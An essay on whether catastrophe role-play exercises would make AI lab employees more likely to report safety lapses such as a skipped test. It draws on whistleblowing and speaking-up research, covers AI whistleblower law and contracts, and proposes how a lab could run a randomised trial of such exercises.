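An exercise can probably teach an engineer at an AI lab what to report, whom to tell and how to word it. It is much less certain that she would then do it. People are bad at predicting whether they would speak up, and contracts, shares and the law also help keep lab staff quiet, which an afternoon of role-play can't change. No one has measured reporting by lab staff after a catastrophe exercise, so the evidence comes from students, office workers, doctors and pilots.

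### From noticing to reporting

Suppose an engineer discovers that her lab skipped a safety test before a launch. She has to take several steps before her discovery makes any difference, and she could stop at any of them.

| Step | What could stop her |
|---|---|
| Notice the gap | She is looking for a bug, and the missing test is one line in a long log |
| See that it matters | The last four models passed that test |
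| Treat it as her job | She assumes the safety team already knows |
| Find the right person | She has never opened the reporting policy |
| Expect a result | The launch date is public and the leaders seem to have decided |
| Accept the cost | Her manager decides her bonus |
| Persist | Her manager tells her that someone is handling it, and nobody is |

A catastrophe exercise mainly affects the second step, by making a missed test look like the start of something terrible. It won't help an engineer who gets stuck at the fourth step.

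In a 2012 study summarised in The Psychologist, Marcia Miceli and colleagues suggest that organisations often concentrate on protecting people who have already reported. They suggest organisations could do more beforehand by teaching staff what counts as enough evidence, discouraging colleagues from brushing concerns aside, and giving staff a stronger sense that they have some leverage. An exercise could help with the first two, but should only try the third if staff really do have leverage.

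### What people say they would do

In an experiment published in 2012, Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange tested students at a Dutch university one at a time. An experimenter told each student about a sensory deprivation study that had made earlier participants panic and hallucinate. He said he wanted to repeat the study and asked the student to recommend it to friends, using words like "superb" and leaving out the bad effects. In the next room, the student found forms for reporting him to a research ethics committee and a mailbox for submitting them.

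Of the 149 students, 77% wrote the recommendation, 14% refused, and 9% reported him. The researchers also described the situation to another 138 students and asked what they would do. 65% said they would report him, 32% would refuse, and 4% would obey, according to a summary on the education site Storyboard That. They thought a smaller share of other students, 37%, would report him.

An engineer who answers a questionnaire after an exercise is in much the same position as the second group. She knows the question is about ethics, she has time to consider it, and nobody is waiting for her to continue the task. If 65% of participants say they would report a skipped test, the lab has learned what they think a good colleague would do.

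The 9% isn't a forecast for AI labs either. The students had only minutes to decide and faced a stranger in a field they didn't know. A lab engineer may have days, can ask colleagues, and understands the test better than her manager does. But the students could report anonymously and had no job to lose, and most of them still obeyed. Those who obeyed, refused and reported showed no significant personality differences, although with only about 14 people reporting, the study could easily have missed some.

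In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments to estimate how much people's behaviour changes when their intentions are strengthened. In each experiment, researchers had strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. On average, the treated groups scored 0.66 standard deviations higher than the untreated groups on intention, but only 0.36 higher on behaviour. The average treated person therefore had a stronger intention than about 75% of untreated people, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64% of them.

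At a lab, a gain in stated willingness to report might change behaviour even less than that. Webb and Sheeran found that intentions had less effect when people lacked control over the behaviour or when others might react to it, and both conditions apply to reporting one's manager.

Intentions predict behaviour fairly well in ordinary surveys, but Sheeran and Webb explain in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that a good predictor in a correlational study needn't have much effect on behaviour when someone deliberately changes it. The engineers who say they would report may well be the ones who do, because they are stubborn or have savings. Persuading other engineers to give the same answer wouldn't change their temperament or finances.

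### Real decisions and imagined ones

Research on whistleblowing has the same problem, since most studies ask people about hypothetical cases. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more closely related to intentions to blow the whistle than to actual whistleblowing. They could not make this comparison for every characteristic. For age, for example, they had data on intentions but not on actions.

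Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, compared intended and actual reporting in a single survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Almost one in five had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their current company, and he asked them whether they had reported it. He asked the others to imagine such a case.

In Oelrich's main analysis, fear of retaliation had about four times as much effect on real decisions as on imagined ones. Each extra point of fear lowered reporting by 0.32 points on a five-point scale in real cases and 0.08 in imagined ones. Compliance measures, such as a code of conduct, a compliance officer and training, had about twice as much effect in real cases as in imagined ones (0.59 against 0.30). Oelrich concludes that people underestimate both effects until they face the choice.

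Some of that difference may come from the scoring. Real decisions scored either 1 or 5, while imagined ones could score anything in between, which tends to make effects look larger in real cases. When Oelrich compared the real decisions with only the most definite imagined answers, fear mattered about equally in both, and compliance measures mattered slightly more in the imagined cases. It is safer to conclude that fear and company procedures both matter in real cases. His results therefore give a lab more reason to fix its reporting procedure than to stage a more frightening exercise.

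Seniority made no detectable difference to whether people had reported, so a lab shouldn't assume that its senior researchers will speak for everyone else.

Loyalty can keep people quiet too. In experiments by Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015), people who had written a short piece in favour of fairness were more willing to blow the whistle than those who had written in favour of loyalty. The fairness group also reported more in a final study, which gave people a real chance to report a co-worker in an online marketplace. That co-worker was a stranger, who is much easier to report than a friend at the next desk. Still, an exercise about a careful lab racing a reckless rival is partly a story about loyalty, and it could leave staff more worried about AI but less willing to embarrass their own lab.

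### Whether the team feels safe

Amy Edmondson, an organisational researcher at Harvard Business School, uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as asking a basic question or admitting a mistake. Psychological safety overlaps with safety climate, but it concerns how people expect colleagues to treat them rather than whether management puts safety ahead of speed.

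Edmondson came to the idea in the 1990s, when she found that hospital units with better leadership and teamwork had more medication errors on record. She had expected them to make fewer errors. Her explanation was that their nurses felt able to admit mistakes. Likewise, a lab that receives more reports after an exercise could have become more open without becoming more dangerous.

She and two colleagues later studied 16 hospitals learning a new kind of heart surgery. The teams that succeeded had practised together beforehand, under surgeons who told them their observations mattered. They may have succeeded because the surgeons who arranged the practice were better leaders. But the practice itself plausibly helped, because it gave nurses a chance to interrupt a surgeon and see how he reacted.

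This kind of safety belongs to a team, so an engineer who plays the US president among strangers probably takes little of it back to work. She would learn more from an exercise with her own manager, if he listened when she objected. If he rolled his eyes, everyone present would feel less safe objecting than before the exercise.

### What practice can improve

The easiest things to teach staff are what counts as a reportable event and where to report it, and teaching them doesn't require a scenario about superintelligence. Anyone can check whether staff have learned this by showing them a few cases and asking whom they would contact.

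Mary Gentile, who teaches business ethics, built a curriculum called Giving Voice to Values around the difficulty of finding the words to raise a concern. Students start with someone who has already decided what is right, and work out what that person should say, to whom, and how the other person will probably reply. Gentile sorts the likely replies into four kinds: this is standard practice, it's too small to matter, it isn't your responsibility, and you would be hurting people who deserve your loyalty. Students write answers to them and practise aloud. Evaluations have mostly measured students' confidence or intentions, which may not show whether they would speak up, given the gap Bocchiaro and his colleagues found between what people predict they would do and what they do.

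People also speak more easily when they know that someone agrees with them. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along about a quarter as often. An exercise could have engineers write down privately whether they would delay a launch, then show the totals. If 14 out of 20 would delay, each of them learns that most of the group agrees with her. The lab should be ready to show the totals even if 17 would launch.

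Airlines have the longest experience of teaching people to speak up. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. His crew knew the fuel was low but did not warn him forcefully enough. After this and similar crashes, airlines developed crew resource management, which trains junior crew to challenge captains and captains to listen. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of the training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved better afterward, though their behavior was often observed in simulators. The reviewers couldn't establish that the training prevented accidents, because accidents are so rare. It would be even harder to show that similar training prevented AI catastrophes.

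The closest thing to a direct test in an AI lab is a study of anaesthetists. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 experienced anaesthetists to take a 50-minute workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and another anaesthetist each did something the participant should have challenged. Those who had already taken the workshop did not speak up measurably more than the others. Participants said afterwards that they had held back because they weren't sure there was a problem or because they respected the other person's experience. They said that a set form of words and a second opinion had helped them speak up.

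A much larger American programme had better results. The Veterans Health Administration trained surgical teams to challenge one another, had them adopt briefings and checklists, and coached them over the following year. Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that the annual death rate among surgical patients fell by 18% over the study period at the 74 hospitals that had taken part, compared with 7% at 34 that hadn't yet. The hospitals weren't randomly assigned, and the checklists may account for much of the improvement. But a briefing at which the surgeon has to ask for concerns gives nurses a chance to speak up every day, which a workshop alone doesn't provide.

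An AI lab could easily copy the briefing. Before each launch, the person in charge would ask every engineer in turn whether any required test was missing. An engineer who knew of a missing test would then have to give a false answer to conceal it, which is harder than not raising the subject.

### What an exercise leaves in place

Many lab staff could lose a lot of money by speaking out. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An exercise might have made him surer that the danger justified the risk, but it would not have reduced the amount he could lose.

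In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little use because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to set up a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after other channels failed.

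Some companies moved in that direction. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy included an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and a promise that non-disparagement clauses would not stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

Google DeepMind staff were still fighting a non-disparagement clause in November 2026. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which protects a company's secrets, a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even when it reveals none. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), citing a Washington Post story, reports that many DeepMind employees in London had to accept the clause to get their jobs, and that dozens joined an internal discussion of it, some comparing it to George Orwell's *1984*. The clause still applies after people leave.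 Google has begun removing it from new contracts but hasn't changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. The company said it didn't plan to enforce the clause against former employees. One employee replied that a clause nobody can enforce exists "to basically intimidate people".

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, gave up on changing the company from inside, though her concern was Google's work for the Israeli and American militaries rather than AI catastrophe. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she wrote to her team about it, asked to discuss it at a meeting, shared articles internally and joined more than 600 colleagues in a petition to the chief executive. A senior manager refused the discussion, the petition failed, and she resigned in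 October. She had been prepared for dismissal, but said "being sued by Google is different". Liguori already had the conviction, words and colleagues that a rehearsal might supply, but she still needed a manager who would allow the discussion and a contract that let her speak afterwards.

Staff can fear retaliation without proof that their company retaliates. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Her former colleagues can't tell who is right, and the cautious ones will probably act as if she was dismissed for objecting.

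### What the law protects

Laws differ mainly over whether a danger has to break a rule before staff can safely report it.

| Law | What staff can report | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A specific danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act | Covers only staff responsible for the most serious safety risks |
| UK whistleblowing law | Danger to anyone's health or safety, even if lawful | Sets stricter conditions for going to the press |
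| EU whistleblower directive | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Offers less for dangers outside those laws |
| Proposed US federal act | A "substantial and specific" danger to the public | Congress had not enacted it by autumn 2026 |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and keep the person who reported informed of progress. But the law defines "catastrophe" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed protection to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds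 a skipped test while fixing a crash might not be covered.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Sayidali and colleagues write that most state whistleblower laws still protect only people who report a breach of the law, with New York the exception.

DeepMind's London staff may have more protection than their contracts suggest. Under a 1998 British law, no agreement can prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, and a disclosure can qualify if someone's safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law. But a researcher who goes to a newspaper has to meet stricter conditions than one who goes to her employer or a regulator. She would need a lawyer to tell her whether she met them, and most people won't consult one just because they saw a worrying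 log file.

The EU's whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to test for a catastrophe could be a breach. The directive could therefore protect employees who report some risks that would otherwise break no law, though they would still have to judge whether their company's testing fell short of the requirement.

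No American federal law does the same for AI company staff. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill introduced by Republican senator Chuck Grassley, went to a Senate committee in May 2025. It would protect people who disclose a serious danger even if they can't identify a law that was broken. Sayidali and colleagues give the Hugging Face breach as an example. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw that risk and told a government body.

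In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House had passed its version of that bill and the Senate's had cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Other proposals have since become more ambitious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

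Even Grassley's bill may leave the contracts partly in place. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to stop companies from using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage reports. American financial regulators already forbid this. AIWI also wants the bill to protect people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

### Risk culture in the EU code

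The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring labs to maintain their staff's readiness to speak up. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Under one of its measures, signatories agree to promote a "healthy risk culture" among the people responsible for systemic risks.

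The code's signs of a healthy culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework. They also include staff using the channels and the company acting properly on their reports, telling workers about its whistleblower policy every year, and not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. These are examples, so a company could try to demonstrate a healthy culture in other ways.

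An exercise would probably improve survey results before it changed how often staff report concerns or how managers respond. Suppose the share of engineers who feel comfortable raising concerns rises from 60% to 80%, but staff still make four reports a year and managers still act on only one. The lab could show a regulator better survey results, but an engineer with a new concern would be no better off. If reports rose to 12 and managers acted on nine, the exercise would look far more useful, even if the survey results hadn't changed.

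### Rehearsing the skipped test

An engineer could rehearse raising a concern about a skipped safety test in a 90-minute exercise with her own team and manager, using the lab's real reporting policy. In the scenario, it is Thursday and the launch is on Monday. The lab's framework requires a test of whether the final model would help someone make a biological weapon. According to the log, the test was run three weeks ago, before the last round of training, so the final model has not been tested. The model is still listed as having passed in the draft safety report.

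The facilitator doesn't tell the team any of this. Each engineer gets five logs, four of which contain harmless oddities, and has ten minutes to decide which to raise. Some will miss the old test date and others will flag everything. Both mistakes are useful to discuss, because colleagues will soon stop reading messages from an engineer who reports every oddity.

She then writes down what she knows separately from what she suspects. She knows the two dates and what the framework requires, and she suspects that someone skipped the test to save time. If she opens with the suspicion, she will probably spend the conversation arguing about motives.

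Next she raises it with a colleague playing her manager, whose replies come from Gentile's list. When he says teams often test an earlier version, she can point to the sentence in the framework that calls for testing the final one. He might say the last round of training was too small to matter, and she could answer that the test takes six hours and would settle the question by tomorrow. If he calls it the safety team's job, she can offer to write to them now and copy him in. If he says a delay would let the team down, she can ask how the team would feel if an outside evaluator found the gap in March. She keeps her request small throughout, because a manager who would never cancel a launch may agree to a six-hour test.

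According to his private card, another engineer noticed the same gap last week and assumed it was fine. He will support her if she asks him. If she never asks, she learns in the debrief that he would have supported her.

The facilitator announces that it is Friday evening. The manager has said that someone is dealing with the problem, but the log shows no new test. Everybody opens the company's real reporting policy and looks for who receives reports, whether they can be anonymous, and how quickly someone will reply. If capable engineers need 20 minutes to find these answers, the company should fix the policy before it runs more exercises.

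The teams then get different endings. In one, the test did run on the final model, but under another name, and the real manager practises thanking the engineer who raised the false alarm. This may be the most valuable five minutes of the session, because most concerns will turn out to be mistaken, and colleagues will remember how the manager treated the person who raised one.

In the other ending, the lab launches on Monday and publishes the report containing the false claim. An independent lawyer explains what the engineer could do. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, so the engineer may be able to report a breach without showing that a catastrophe is likely. Whether the act protects her depends on her job. She should get advice before copying any documents. The lawyer gives everyone a number to call.

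Before leaving, each engineer writes an if-then plan, such as "If a required test is missing, I will write to the safety lead the same day." In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of such plans and found that they improved goal achievement by about 0.65 standard deviations. Many of those goals were personal, such as exercising more, and no manager opposed them. The plan should still help with ordinary reasons for silence, such as forgetting, putting it off, or assuming that somebody else has already raised the concern.

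## How could a lab test an exercise without misleading or harming its staff?

A lab could test the skipped-test rehearsal, or any other exercise, by giving it to some teams and a lecture to others, then comparing the two groups over six months. The harder problems are finding enough participants and getting honest answers from staff whose employer has a stake in what they believe.

Employers have already run trials like this on other subjects. The closest model is an experiment in *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019). A global company invited 10,983 employees to an hour of online training, and 3,016 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned them to either a course on bias or a course in the same style on listening and psychological safety. Over the following months, the company emailed them about programmes that seemed unrelated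 to the training. One email asked them to name colleagues they would like to mentor over coffee, and the researchers counted how many women they named.

The bias course shifted attitudes towards women by about 0.15 standard deviations. It had no detectable overall effect on any of the three measured behaviours towards women, although some groups of employees did change their behaviour. If the company had used only a questionnaire, it would have thought the course had worked.

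### Exercise now or exercise later

At an AI lab, the trial could run like this:

1. Outside researchers publish their plan, including the main outcome and how they will analyse it.
2. They invite teams to take part and ask each person privately for consent.
3. Everyone answers a questionnaire, and the researchers collect company records for the previous six months.
4. The researchers draw lots. Half the teams do the exercise, and the other half hear a lecture of the same length on the same material.
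5. Everyone answers the questionnaire again at the end of the session and six months later.
6. The groups swap, so the lecture teams now get the exercise.

*Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) recommends recruiting people before randomly assigning their teams. If a manager already knows that her team will do role-play, the sceptics may stay away. The exercise group would then look more worried than the lecture group simply because of who attended.

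The control group attends a lecture because almost any afternoon spent on a subject teaches people something. A review of disaster training, *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management*, reports that lectures alone improved preparedness, though adding tabletop exercises improved it more. If a lab compared its exercise with an ordinary afternoon's work, it could credit the role-play with gains that a lecture would also have produced. The lecture should therefore cover the same missing test and reporting policy as the exercise. Chang and colleagues used a course on psychological safety as their control, which wouldn't suit a lab because it might itself make engineers more willing to speak up.

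If the exercise and lecture groups improve equally, the lab learns that it can use whichever session is cheaper, but it can't be sure that either was better than nothing. To find out, it would need a third group that gets no session until later.

Randomising whole teams has drawbacks too, and Hemming and Taljaard prefer to randomise individuals wherever possible, even at the risk that people in one group pass on what they learned to the other. That makes an effect look smaller, but researchers can allow for it. They could follow this advice for a game among strangers. But an exercise in which an engineer rehearses an objection with her own team and manager needs whole teams, because she can't do it while half the team sits in a lecture. The researchers should also randomise safety teams separately from other teams. Otherwise most of the safety teams could end up in one group by chance.

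### What to measure

| Outcome | Measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Risk perception | Probability of an AI catastrophe by a stated date, with reasons | The number rises but the reasons don't change |
| Safety climate | Agreement with statements such as "My manager would accept a day's delay to rerun a test" | People answer as if their manager will see |
| Knowledge of reporting | Five short cases: whom would you contact, and how? | People can know the channel and never use it |
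| Speaking up and whistleblowing | Concerns filed, and how many were well founded | More reports can mean more openness or more problems |
| Project choice | Working time moved between projects, and requests to move | Managers decide many of the moves |

When a lab asks staff for a probability, it should ask for a number rather than a range. Kestin and Soares offered their Harvard audience seven ranges, of which the lowest was "under 5%" and the middle ones were 20 points wide. An engineer whose estimate quadrupled from 1% to 4% would tick the same box before and after the exercise. Two readers who don't know which session she attended could also judge whether the reasons she gives include anything a colleague could check.

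Existing safety-climate scales come mostly from factories, building sites and hospitals, so before using one, the researchers would have to rewrite its questions for people who train models and test the new version on a few teams.

Counting concerns is awkward because the most useful reporting channels are anonymous. The researchers could give the two groups different web addresses for the same form, which would show how many reports came from each group without revealing who sent them. They should publish only the totals, because if one report came from a team of eight, the team's manager could probably guess who wrote it.

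A lab could also copy the coffee invitation. Six weeks after the sessions, it could invite all its engineers to volunteer to write a dissent report on another team's training run, without mentioning the exercise. Volunteering takes time, so it is better evidence than a questionnaire answer. To avoid misleading anyone, the lab should state in the consent form that the researchers will count some ordinary workplace decisions, even if it doesn't specify which.

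A lab should not use participants' confidence as its main measure of an exercise. *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings* reports that staff at care homes and similar places felt significantly more prepared to handle an outbreak after a tabletop exercise, but it did not measure whether they acted differently.

### How many people it would take

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't (5% significance). To compare two averages, each group then needs about

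n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Suppose the exercise has an effect of 0.3, which would put the average participant above about 62% of the lecture group. Each group then needs about 175 people.

The study needs more people if they come from the same teams, because eight people who share a manager tend to give similar answers and so provide less information than eight strangers. If the correlation between answers within teams of eight is 0.1, the researchers have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7, which brings each group to about 300 people.

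The questionnaire before the session considerably reduces the number of people needed, because the researchers can adjust for what each person already thought. They multiply the sample size by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between people's answers before and after the session. If r is 0.7, each group needs about 150 people, but 0.7 is probably optimistic. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) calculated 464 such correlations from 20 health trials. They averaged 0.50 and tended to fall as the time between measurements increased. With a six-month gap, a lab should plan on a correlation of 0.5 and about 225 people per group.

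| What the trial is trying to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Effect of 0.3, drawing lots for individuals | 175 |
| Same effect, teams of eight | 300 |
| Same, with a baseline correlation of 0.7 | 150 |
| Same, with a baseline correlation of 0.5 | 225 |
| Effect of 0.15, teams of eight, baseline correlation of 0.5 | 900 |
| Reporting rises from 2% to 4%, ignoring teams | 1,140 |
| Same rise, correlation of 0.1 within teams | 1,940 |

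With 225 people per group, the trial needs 56 teams. If staff volunteered at the same rate as in Chang and colleagues' experiment, about 27%, the lab would have to invite more than 1,600 people to get 450, and more still to allow for those who resign or stop answering within six months. Following up with people who resign is especially important because leaving is itself a project choice, so the researchers should ask all participants for a private address at the start.

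Detecting an effect as small as the one on attitudes in the diversity experiment would take 900 people per group. That experiment is also a reason to analyse sceptical and worried engineers separately. Attitudes changed most among groups of employees who had been less supportive of women, but it was mainly the already supportive groups who named more women to mentor. An AI exercise might likewise alarm the sceptics without changing what they do, and prompt the already worried to act without alarming them further.

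Reporting is much harder to test. Labs don't publish how often their staff file concerns, so suppose that 2% of engineers do so in six months and that the exercise doubles this to 4%. In a trial with 225 people per group, about nine people would report after the exercise and four or five after the lecture. Such a trial would detect the doubling less than a quarter of the time. A reliable test would need about 1,140 people per group, before adjusting for teams. The same multiplier for teams works for yes-or-no outcomes such as filing a report, according to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*. A correlation of 0.1 within teams would raise the number to about 1,940, although the correlation could well be lower for something so rare.

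A single lab may therefore be unable to test the outcome that matters most. Several labs could run the same trial and let outsiders combine the results, but the labs would have to agree on which exercise to use and what counts as a concern.

Alternatively, a lab could create more occasions to report. Companies already do this with simulated phishing emails, which imitate the fake emails that trick people into giving away passwords. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) covers 14,773 employees whose company sent them such emails over 15 months and gave them a button for reporting suspicious messages. An AI lab could similarly leave a test out of a practice log. If 30% of the lecture group and 45% of the exercise group reported the omission, about 270 people per group would be enough to detect the difference, even allowing for teammates behaving alike.

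The lab should tell staff beforehand that some logs will contain planted errors, and keep those logs well away from real release decisions. Even so, an engineer might dismiss a real fault as another test. Reporting a planted error also takes less courage than telling a manager that a launch should wait, so the test would mostly measure whether people notice and report problems.

### Harm as an outcome

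Some participants would already be under strain. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models, had taken leave or had counselling for their mental health. In *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가*, an account of the story for the South Korean newspaper ETNews, 이 (2026) writes that four people familiar with the matter pointed to the intense testing before each release and to how fast AI was improving and spreading.

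Others describe fear inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the BBC that staff still there were frightened, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). In February, Hieu Pham of OpenAI wrote that he could "finally feel the existential threat" from AI, as Axios reported in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

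Four sources, one former employee and one post can't show how common distress is or what causes it. A model tester who can't sleep may be afraid of extinction, or she may have worked three weekends in a row. A gentler scenario won't help her much if long hours are the main problem, so the questionnaire should cover both possible causes, with a standard anxiety scale and questions about hours, exhaustion and whether staff can stop thinking about work in their time off.

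The lecture group would show how much distress to expect without the role-play. Researchers should check for distress on the day and again a week later, since someone can leave an exciting game in good spirits and lie awake later. They should also allow for distress to fall, because some engineers may be relieved to discover that their colleagues worry about the same things.

Averages could miss rare but severe reactions. Even if none of the 225 people in the exercise group had one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.3%. The lab therefore can't wait for the trial's results before offering help. It should tell people in advance that the scenario involves mass deaths, let them leave without giving a reason, and pay for a counsellor who doesn't report to the company. Someone independent should be able to stop the trial. Not running the exercise in the weeks before a launch would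 also be kinder, although Google's experience with its ethics workshops suggests that teams may need the discussion most then.

The researchers should measure fatalism separately, because frightened people who see no remedy often try to manage their fear instead of the danger. Before and after the exercise, they could ask each engineer to estimate the risk if her lab carries on as it is and the risk if it adopts the best safeguards she can think of. Suppose she says 10% and 6% before the exercise, and 20% and 19% afterwards. Her first estimate has doubled, but she now thinks the safeguards would remove one percentage point of risk instead of four. If the researchers asked only for the first estimate, they would count the exercise as a success and miss her fatalism.

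A rehearsal that goes well can instead leave people too confident. The phishing study found something similar. In some groups, employees who fell for a simulated email saw a web page explaining what they had missed, with tips and an instructional video. This voluntary training made employees more likely to fall for later emails. Lain and colleagues suggest that it may have given them a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up study, interviewed 25 participants and observed that phishing training could cause misunderstandings and overconfidence.

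A team that stops a fictional AI in an exercise might assume that it could stop a real one. To test this, the researchers could ask every team to predict how long it would take to find the right person to halt a training run, then time them in an announced drill a month later. A team that predicts five minutes and takes 20 is overconfident. If the exercise teams underestimate the time by more than the lecture teams do, the exercise probably made them overconfident.

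People may also say things they don't believe. An engineer at one lab may be afraid of sounding alarmist in front of her manager, while an engineer at another may be afraid of sounding complacent. To check for this, the facilitator can hold an open vote on delaying the launch right after the private one, before anyone sees or discusses the results. If 12 out of 20 people would delay in private but 18 raise their hands, social pressure is changing votes. The anonymous questionnaire afterwards could also ask, "Did you say anything today that you don't believe?"

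Finally, a rehearsal can reveal a real danger. An engineer looking for a missing test in a fictional scenario may remember a real test that is missing, and the researchers can't wait six months to report it. Before the session, everyone should know which conversations are confidential and what the facilitator has to report.

### An employer with a stake in the answer

A lab that runs an exercise about AI catastrophe is trying to influence what its employees believe about its product. Employers often do this with safety courses, but an oil company's courses don't usually cover whether the world should have oil. The lab can also promote or dismiss the people it is trying to persuade.

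A lab has a conflict of interest whether the exercise reassures or alarms its staff. Reassurance may mean fewer delays, leaks and resignations, while alarmed staff may work harder to beat less careful rivals. Alarm can also make the lab's product look powerful. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. If he is right, a lab running a catastrophe exercise would be teaching its staff a myth spread by its own industry.

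Some researchers have given up well-paid jobs over catastrophic risk from AI, which makes it hard to believe that the fear is only marketing. But they could be sincere and still have picked up the belief at work, which is a good reason to be careful about any exercise their employer designs.

A defender of the exercises could answer that labs already shape their staff's beliefs through launch parties, speeches by the chief executive and shares in the company, and that cancelling the exercise would leave those influences in place. Staff also have a reasonable claim to hear about the dangers of what they are making, as chemical plant workers do. These are good reasons to discuss the risks openly, but they don't justify steering staff towards a conclusion the lab chose in advance.

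Disclosing the aims is the easiest safeguard. The invitation could say, "We want to know whether this session changes your views, in either direction, and whether it makes you readier to raise concerns." Disclosure makes demand effects more likely, but hiding the purpose would mislead participants. It is better to disclose it and rely more on what participants do in the following months than on what they write on the day.

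Voluntary attendance is difficult to arrange. Hemming and Taljaard warn against randomising groups as a way of avoiding individual consent, and a manager who signs up her whole team hasn't obtained its members' consent. Each person should be able to refuse by telling the outside researchers, not the manager. Colleagues would still notice who was absent, so the researchers could excuse one or two people from every team at random. An absence then wouldn't show what anyone thinks about AI. Attendance should never appear in a performance review. The results would apply only to people willing to take part, but that limitation is worth accepting to keep attendance voluntary.

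The scenario should have several endings: the AI escapes, the engineers catch it, or the alarm turns out to be false. A dice roll could decide which ending each team gets, and everyone should hear about the others in the debrief. Random endings would also let the researchers test whether the ending itself sways people. If estimates of the risk rise after a disaster and fall after a rescue, people are responding to the randomly chosen ending rather than to anything they learned about AI. A two-ending version with about 112 people per ending could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations or more, so it could miss a smaller effect.

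Outside facilitators would help people talk more freely, but the lab would still choose and pay them, and those who run AI games for a living tend to be worried about AI. It would be better to have a worried researcher and a sceptical one approve the script together. They might disagree about how likely each step is, but they should be able to agree that the story doesn't hide its weak points.

Publishing the results would do more to deter manipulation, if the lab gives up control of them before seeing any. The phishing study is an encouraging precedent. The company designed the fake emails and hosted the training, while the academics advised on the experiment, received anonymised data and published the finding that the training had backfired. The academics didn't name the company, but readers could probably guess which AI lab had taken part in an exercise because there are only a handful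 of leading ones. The contract should let the lab remove technical secrets from the report but not unwelcome findings, including any harm to participants.

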